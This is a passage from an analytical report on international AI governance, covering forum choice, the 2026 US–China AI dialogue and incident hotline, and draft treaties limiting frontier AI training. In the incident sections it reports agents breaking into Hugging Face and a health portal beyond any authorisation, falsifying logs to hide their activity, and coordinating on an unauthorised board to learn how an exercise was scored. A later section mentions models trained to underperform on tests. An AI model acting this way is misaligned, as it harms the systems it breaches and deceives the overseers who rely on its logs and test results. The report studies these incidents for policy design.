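The main dispute was over private companies. The United States, an observer at the Council rather than a member, wanted the obligations to apply to public bodies, with each country free to extend them to companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered, but the Europeans also wanted the United States to sign, because nearly all the leading developers outside China were American. The final text requires each country to address the risks from private AI, either by applying the treaty's obligations to companies or by taking "other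 appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

These exceptions remove most of what a frontier agreement would cover, since private companies train the models and the greatest concerns are about security. The drafters also gained little by making them. The United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, but Magliveras found that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed by August 2026 and none had ratified. The EU had not finished its own procedure, although the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) had gone to the member states fourteen months earlier.

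The EU's AI Act was easier to pass because no single member state could veto it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, but blocking a law takes at least four member states. The binding rules survived in a reduced form, and all three countries eventually voted for them. If the EU had required unanimity, any one of the three could have insisted on codes of conduct alone.

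Negotiators can therefore roughly judge what a bloc can offer from its decision rule. ASEAN works by consensus, so they can expect it to offer voluntary guidance or a promise that requires little of any member. Seven of its eleven members have joined WAICO, while Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste have not, so ASEAN cannot for now take a common position for or against the Chinese organisation. The African Union can in principle decide by a two-thirds majority, but it has few ways to make outvoted members comply.

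The choice of forum also depends on whether states share its members' values. The preamble of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) refers to extending cooperation to other states that "share the same values". That wording helps hold the members together but makes the convention an unlikely place to bring in China.

### Matching a term to a forum

It is usually a mistake to pick one forum for a whole agreement, because its terms need different participants. A negotiator can take each term separately:

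1. Write the term in one sentence that names who has to do what.
2. List the states whose absence would defeat it, and rule out any forum that one of them has refused to join or work with.
3. Check the forum's mandate. WAICO, the UN panel and the Council of Europe convention all leave out military AI.
4. Find out who could block the term under the forum's decision rule, and whether they would want to.
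5. Ask whether the forum has the staff, money and secrecy that the term needs.
6. If no forum passes, settle the text in a smaller group and take it to the larger ones afterwards, with the definitions unchanged.

Applied to five possible terms, the procedure gives these starting points:

| Term | Who must take part | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on frontier training | The United States and China | Direct talks between them |
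| Cutting off chips to violators | The countries that make the chips and equipment | A small group of suppliers |
| Common methods for testing models | Governments with their own testing bodies | The network of safety institutes, with China as a guest |
| A shared assessment of the risks | Scientists whom both great powers trust | The UN panel |
| Not hosting forbidden training runs | Any state with enough electricity and land | WAICO, ASEAN and the African Union, using the same text |

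The third row is the least certain, since the network's members might refuse to share methods with China, and China might not accept guest status. The last row depends on the first, because other countries cannot promise to refuse forbidden training runs until there is agreement on which runs are forbidden.

Even a suitable forum can become a place to avoid a decision. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, in a body that works by consensus, and they still have no treaty. In March 2022 Russia refused to approve the agenda, so the delegates had to meet informally. Several kinds of behaviour suggest that a government is using a forum in this way:

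- It welcomes talks but rejects any date for producing a text.
- It reopens the agenda or a definition that the parties have already settled.
- It proposes moving to a larger or newer body when a text is nearly ready.
- It keeps sending officials who have no authority to agree to anything.
- It speeds up the activity that the talks are supposed to limit.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. A small country may send a junior diplomat because it has nobody else, and a government that asks for a larger forum may think the smaller one unfair. It helps to ask who gains from delay. In frontier AI, that is usually whoever expects to be further ahead by the end of it, so both great powers may be tempted to wait. An easy test is to propose something small with a deadline, such as agreeing within 60 days on what counts as a serious incident. A government that wants an agreement has little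 reason to refuse, and one that misses several such deadlines is probably stalling.

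## Starting with terms that rivals accept: the US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their trade negotiators also discussed AI in New York. Nothing they agreed to limits what a developer may train, but the talks are still the best available guide to what the two rivals will accept and how much remains to be done after they make a small promise.

### From Beijing to New York

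American and Chinese officials had held only one round of AI talks before, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a mismatch between the delegations. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which apparently aimed to manage specific risks. China seemed to treat the talks more as part of steadying the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks.

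Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had presented the summit as a set of "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. Both governments claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares their statements and finds that they meant different things by it, which Liu calls "a mutually useful ambiguity".

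The dialogue started late. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the talks still had no date, delegations or agenda. Beijing expected to spend another month deciding which ministries to send, and it preferred technical talks to political ones.

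In the end, the trade negotiators took on AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed this to the trade teams' frequent meetings and stable channel, and predicted that AI talks under those teams would lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and in one sentence at the end. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

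### The break-ins that made a channel urgent

Between May and September, the United States shifted its emphasis from terrorists and criminals to incidents, including accidents with the developers' own systems, most likely because of what happened in July.

From 11 to 13 July, during a safety exercise, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers around the world, including many Chinese ones, publish their models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another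 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercise was scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

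No government ordered either intrusion, but to the victim, hundreds of coordinated intruders who falsify logs would look much like state hackers. If the target had been in China, even OpenAI could not have explained the attack to Beijing during the first week after it.

### Two accounts of each outcome

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments on AI |
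| New York, 20 September | A proposed alert system for threats to national security | "Dialogues on AI-related issues" |
| Washington, 25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting again by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", meeting again in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans always involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | More cooperation on AI, which must stay under human control |

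The two accounts are closest on the September agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither defined what counts as an incident.

The United States and China openly disagreed only over the term "super intelligence", which Beijing did not adopt, although Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The term could cause trouble in a legal text. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, but it ordinarily means AI far more capable than people, so a channel for "SI incidents", read literally, might cover no system yet built. Negotiators could avoid the problem by defining an incident by what happened, such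 as a break-in, without naming the technology.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* points out that he promised nothing about limiting development. It also quotes China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, who said that cooperation might not solve every problem but that no problem could be solved without it.

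The accounts diverge most over the Shenzhen meeting. According to Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The statement about military decisions comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contains it. By contrast, both governments published the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. Xinhua's wording is consistent with Bessent's claim, but also with a general remark about AI.

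Bessent also gave more than one version, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first rule but probably not the second. The same might be true of the ship's guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

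Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how even the narrower rule will work. They would have to settle which actions are "major", whether cyberattacks count, and whether a person must approve each target or only the start of an operation. They have also not announced any way to check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved but might decide very little.

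It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue's promised November session separately from the leaders' meeting. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin do not seem to have mentioned AI in their joint statement in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists the statement's subjects as UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts.

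### Designing the channel

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that the two governments already have a hotline between Beijing and Washington, set up in 1998, and a direct line between their defence officials, set up in 2008. It suggests that an AI hotline could build on these, for example to tell the Chinese military that a system is behaving in a way nobody intended. But someone must first discover the problem and decide that it justifies a call, and most of the design work concerns those two steps.

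A government cannot report incidents that its companies have not disclosed to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has only parts of such a system. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule seems to be written mainly for organisations under attack, so a developer whose agent attacked someone else might not have to report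 it.

The threshold for telling the other government is harder to agree on. Triolo suggests notification when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Another method comes from the International Health Regulations, under which a country answers four yes-or-no questions about a disease outbreak and must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if at least two answers are yes. For AI, the questions could be whether the harm is serious, whether the system's behaviour was unexpected, whether the incident could cross a border, and whether the other side could mistake it for a deliberate attack.

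| Trigger for a notice | Hugging Face | Australian health portal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a system in either country | Yes | No, because the portal was in neither |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Unclear | Unclear |
| A threat to national security | Washington would decide | Washington would decide |
| Two yes answers to the four questions | Yes | Probably |

The national security test, which the United States proposed in New York, is probably the easiest to sign because it lets each government judge for itself. It is also the easiest to evade. The four questions would catch more cases but would also produce some false alarms. The false alarms may be useful, since staff who exchange a message every week will know whom to call in an emergency.

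Deliberate misuse needs separate treatment. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A developer can usually investigate its own accident, but if criminals download a Chinese open-weight model and use it in an attack, Beijing and the developer may know nothing about it. Bessent has called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks, so a channel that covered misuse from the start could fill with accusations, and it would be safer to begin with accidents.

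Both sides then need a technical contact who is always on duty. Triolo thinks existing safety institutes or new regulators could provide the staff. Trade officials can negotiate the arrangement, but they are poorly placed to read server logs. CAISI, which tests models for the US government, is an obvious candidate on the American side. China would have to choose among several ministries.

The United States and Russia set up something similar for cyber incidents in 2013. Their computer emergency teams could exchange technical details, and formal notices went through centres that had handled nuclear messages since 1988. A separate line connected senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but Russia continued to deny involvement. A channel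 like this can correct a misunderstanding, but it has little effect on a government that is acting deliberately.

A notice can also give away secrets. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. If an American notice described the flaw that an agent had exploited, Chinese hackers could use it before anyone repaired it. The notice would also show what an unreleased American model could do. A first message could therefore contain only what the other side needs to limit the damage:

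- when the incident began, and whether it is still going on;
- which systems and network addresses it affects;
- whether the sender believes it was an accident, and how confident it is;
- how to block or stop the AI system;
- when the next message will come.

Model weights, source code and details of unrepaired flaws would stay out.

The last part of the design is a rule for involving leaders. Sisson says that they should hear quickly about anything that affects the command and control of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems. A short list of such cases, written in advance, would help because officials may hesitate to wake a president over something they do not understand. Even with a list, the other side may still refuse a call. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

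### One accident, day by day

Suppose the agents of July 2026 had broken into a hospital network in Chengdu on the same dates, and that the channel had already existed.

1. **11 July.** The hospital's systems begin to fail, and it reports the attack to the Chinese authorities within hours. They find hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American servers.
2. **12 July.** Beijing's technical contact asks Washington for an explanation. Washington asks the American developers, and OpenAI has not yet found the cause. The honest answer is that nobody knows, which is also what a guilty government would send.
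3. **13 July.** The attack ends. Some officials in Beijing want to retaliate.
4. **20 July.** OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and tells the American contact. Lawyers and intelligence officials now argue over how much to disclose.
5. **22 July.** A notice reaches Beijing, which asks for the logs. The agents have falsified some of them.

The process stalls at three points, and a better phone line between the governments would not fix any of them. To shorten the first delay, each government would have to require its developers to search their records within hours of a foreign query. If the governments agreed beforehand on what a notice should contain, they would have less to argue about on 20 July. Developers could prevent the problem with the logs by storing copies where their agents cannot alter them.

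The logs matter because a government that attacked on purpose could also claim an accident. Say that Beijing initially sees a 20% chance that the attack was accidental. It expects Washington always to report a real accident, and to invent one after half of its deliberate attacks. The American notice then raises the chance of an accident to only

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

If Beijing can check the logs and expects Washington to risk a false claim after only a tenth of deliberate attacks, the same notice raises the chance to

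0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

The percentages are invented, but they show that an assurance alone may do little in the situation the channel is meant for. Like the logs, a record of accurate notices about smaller accidents would help by making a false claim seem less likely.

### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of a modest start expect it to grow. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that begins with easy exchanges of information and "ratchets up" to real technical and political cooperation. Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, writes that nothing can replace direct contact between governments, even if it is "quite modest at first". Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that talks start with how to test models for extreme risks. It notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests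 for such risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

The best evidence for this view comes from military talks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing AI dialogue that borrows from the two countries' consultations on safety at sea, which began in 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the leaders were in Shenzhen. But China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. Lasting nearly thirty years is a good record for a safety measure, but the consultations have stayed limited to safety at sea, so they offer little support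 for the idea of a ratchet.

Another discouraging precedent comes from the two militaries, which agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". They had not announced one by early December, and The Korea Times relays a report that progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves.

The opposite worry is that a channel lets both governments look responsible while they keep racing. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the negotiators to discuss the speed of frontier development. Some supporters like the talks because they avoid that subject. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours crisis channels, which would not constrain American developers, and warns against any drift towards enforceable limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser,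 has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

In its warning, R Street assumes that small steps lead to larger agreements, since it points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on biological weapons also began as talks. The history is less clear about whether one step leads to the next. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and agreed to ban most nuclear tests that August, but the Cuban missile crisis the year before had given them a strong reason to do both.

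The channel is unlikely to have displaced a limit in 2026, since neither government publicly proposed one and Trump repeatedly refused to risk the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. On that view, the governments gave up very little for a channel that might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which is enough to justify it. The worry about displacing a limit would become more serious after a bad accident, when leaders under pressure to restrict development could point to the channel as proof that they had already acted.

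### New chip restrictions in the same week

The Commerce Department's chip restrictions of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft them, so the department that led the AI talks also worked on the restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi met Trump at the airport with a hug.

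Frudd reports that Bessent told CNBC the race and the military understanding were "two very different" matters, and that keeping humans involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". His view is plausible for the terms agreed so far. A warning about a runaway agent helps both countries and hardly changes which of them is ahead, so neither has to worry much about relative gains. The argument is less plausible for larger agreements, because China would probably refuse a limit on training while Washington was still cutting off its supply of chips.

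The November talks survived the restrictions, which suggests that both leaders wanted to keep the two matters separate, but they may not be able to continue doing so. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same with an AI channel. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, insisted that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written definition of an AI incident would be a modest request there, since neither side would have to give up any chips.

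## Drafting a limit on frontier development and its end

The 2026 talks produced no limit on frontier development, but researchers outside government have drafted several so that leaders would have a text ready if an accident changed their minds. A draft has to specify what it limits and when the limit ends.

### What an agreement could limit

The least intrusive kind of limit is a red line, a promise never to use AI for certain things. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. Only an actual attack would break the promise, so nobody has to inspect a data centre. The main losers would be armed forces and intelligence agencies that want to keep those options. But a red line does nothing about a system that could cross it but hasn't yet. It would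 also have been of little use in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders from any government.

A stricter agreement would require tests before release. Belfield suggests that developers submit a risk assessment before a large training run, much as nuclear operators do before building a plant, and that independent testers later examine the finished model. A regulator could then block its release. Developers would lose time, and those that publish their weights would probably face the hardest tests. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for known dangers miss the ones nobody has thought of. Tests also tend to come late, when the company may already be using the model in-house or a thief may have copied it.

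A limit on training compute takes effect before the model exists. It is measured in FLOP, which inspectors can check against the number of chips and the hours they ran. The United States would lose most, since computing power is its largest advantage over China. The limit does not cover gains from better training methods or from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

Limiting research closes part of that gap, but it requires counting projects and the people working on them, which are much harder to define than FLOP. AI researchers would lose the most, including some at universities who have never trained a large model. A few people with a new idea and ordinary computers could still escape notice.

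The most intrusive limit is a full pause, under which nobody may create a model more capable than the best existing ones. This would hurt companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic most, because investors value them largely for models they have not built yet. Existing models would stay in use during a pause, and people keep finding ways to get better results from them.

### The MIRI draft, article by article

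The most detailed text, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would limit both compute and research to prevent superintelligence. They call its numbers best guesses and acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it.

| Article | Main terms |
|---|---|
| I | No party develops superintelligence or lets anyone under its jurisdiction do so |
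| II | Definitions and thresholds |
| III | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, sets policy; a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work |
| IV | Limits on training runs |
| V | Within 120 days, parties place all but the smallest groups of AI chips in declared sites |
| VI | The Technical Body coordinates the monitoring of chip factories; outsiders normally get no AI chips or chip-making equipment |
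| VII | Owners accept continuous monitoring of declared chips, or switch them off if monitoring is inadequate |
| VIII | Limits on research |
| IX | Each party has an agency that enforces the research limits |
| X | Parties share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and inspect suspected sites |
| XI | A party accused of a breach acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days |
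| XII | Parties may act against anyone who is building superintelligence, by force as a last resort |
| XIII | The Technical Body tests new models to see whether the thresholds need changing |
| XIV | The Council alone amends the text; all parties meet every three years to review it |
| XV | No end date; a party may leave on 12 months' notice but must give up or disable its AI chips |

Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits has superintelligence as its aim. Inspectors then need to prove only that a developer exceeded a number, whatever it intended. The numbers in Article IV are these:

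- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers may train freely.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** developers submit their code and data in advance and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no training, except for safe uses that the Technical Body approves, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.
- **Models older than the agreement:** no further training above 10²³ FLOP.

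The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the present frontier. Training GPT-4 took 20 times that much compute, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models.

The rule on chips supports the rule on training. A party must declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore train a small model without permission, but training a forbidden one would be very slow.

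Article VIII restricts work on better training methods for general models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and advances in AI chips and their manufacture. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, remains unrestricted. The chip restrictions would hurt the middle powers whose cooperation the agreement needs, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to halt progress in some of their most valuable industries.

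The Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the Technical Body. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. These rules make the limits hard to weaken. They also protect the two founders, because the Council must agree unanimously before anyone makes a surprise inspection, and apparently before it finds a party in breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to rely on their own intelligence about each other, so in practice the institutions would mainly police other countries.

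### Why a fixed compute limit loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute they need falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at a limit *L* will achieve as much as a run of *L* × *g*ᵗ would have at the start.

Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3. The figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. For a limit that stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, that range gives:

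| Compute needed halves every | Yearly gain | What the limit is worth after 3 years | Time until it allows a model like GPT-4 | Time until a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.9×10²⁴ FLOP | 5.0 years | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |

If training algorithms became a hundred times more efficient, negotiators would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP to keep it as strict as it was on the first day. Sixteen undeclared chips can do 10²² FLOP of training in a week, so monitoring would have to extend to ever smaller groups of chips and eventually, Scher and colleagues fear, to home computers.

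The estimate is based on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict text, which may not be a good guide to current systems. A rough check suggests it is not too high. Kimi K2 Thinking came out 32 months after GPT-4 and outscored it with a fifth of the compute, which implies a gain of at least 1.8 times a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute. But a limit would probably slow the gains, since researchers find many improvements by running large experiments.

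Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research that produces the gains. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly, using broad tests of ability. The panel could lower the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without a new law. Rival powers have no commission with that authority over them, and under the MIRI draft either great power could block a permanent reduction. It would be safer to write a yearly reduction into the agreement and require consensus to stop it.

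### Plan A: a limit with a date

Another approach is to cap what AI can do, however much compute it takes. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, recommend a plan of this kind, which they call Plan A. They wrote it as a scenario but present it as what should happen, not as a forecast. In their view superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the stages:

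- **2029:** the United States and China agree to stop developing new models for a time, while existing ones keep running.
- **2030:** most other countries join them in a consortium that manages development.
- **2030 to 2035:** AI advances as far as the level of the best human experts.
- **2035 to 2039:** it stays there while researchers learn to train honest AI and to check that they have succeeded.
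- **2040:** development towards superintelligence resumes.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) dates the pause itself to 2035, when frontier development halts at the expert level. How long such a pause could last between rivals depends on how quickly each side could respond to a secret breach.

The MIRI draft would ban much AI research, whereas under Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Public research makes secret progress less valuable and spreads power more widely, but it also gives away the American lead, which Trump has refused to risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the MIRI draft, too, "cedes the U.S. technological lead".

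The planners also considered a complete and permanent pause. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they expect it would collapse within years or decades and the race would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions. They also think a secret project would be more likely to succeed the longer the pause lasted.

A cap on capability avoids the drift of a compute limit, but it requires a way to measure capability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion. A developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests, and governments would disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. Finke therefore prefers a limit that is easier to check, such as one on compute, with agreed conditions for relaxing it.

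### How earlier treaties end

Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that states what must be achieved for the treaty to end. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for leaving | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least to the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan's notice ended it |
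| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, though many members dispute that its exit was valid |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1985 and 1987 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first four | None |
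| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | None |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 1 year, longer if the state is at war | None |

Even if no state leaves a treaty, some may be breaking it. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated it. A state that expects no inspections may find it easier to stay and cheat than to withdraw. States may also be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The law of treaties sometimes allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks that an outsider catching up in AI might qualify.

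### Choosing the condition for relaxing a limit

Finke judges possible conditions by four ranked criteria. The first is accuracy, or whether a condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. The second is sovereignty, or how free each state remains to change its mind. The third is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. The fourth is precedent, or whether something similar has worked before.

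| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit is permanent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global project takes over development | Medium | Low | High | Low |
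| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties settle later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's own judgements. Progress in preparedness rates highest on the most important criterion, but nobody knows how to measure that progress. One of Finke's examples is a defence against misuse that Anthropic tested. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, no hired tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When Anthropic opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

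A condition that ends the limit after a period without incidents is easier to check, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could sabotage it by causing an incident. A quiet period with weak models would also be little evidence of how safe stronger ones are.

Finke therefore recommends settling the condition later. The limit would apply from the first day and last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The model is the ozone regime, in which governments first promised research in 1985 and agreed binding cuts two years later. Finke adds the immediate limit because AI moves much faster than ozone loss did.

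Much depends on what happens if the parties deadlock. Under Finke's proposal the limit lapses unless they extend it, so a government that wants to race again can simply reject every condition. The MIRI draft keeps the limit in force until the Council lifts it, so either great power could block its removal after the danger had passed. One compromise would be to raise the limit by a small fixed step each year that the parties fail to agree.

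### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Suppose a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a site for them. According to Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time a four-month site opened, or up to eight months before the opening of a site that took a year.

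If an outsider takes *b* months to build a training site, a member gives notice of withdrawal *d* months after construction starts, and the notice lasts *n* months, the outsider can train alone for *d* + *n* − *b* months. With *b* = 4 and *n* = 4, the outsider gains a month of training alone for each month the member takes to notice the site and react. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, so with the same *b* the outsider would have eight months alone even if the member reacted at once. Scher and colleagues accept this because they intend members to respond to outsiders by denying them chips and, if that fails, by stopping them, not by withdrawing.

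Four months' notice is fairly short. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Finke chose the period to protect a member threatened by an outsider. When the departing member is itself the threat, those who stay will want longer notice, especially if that member keeps its data centres and can start training as soon as its withdrawal takes effect. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

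### Objections and the drafters' replies

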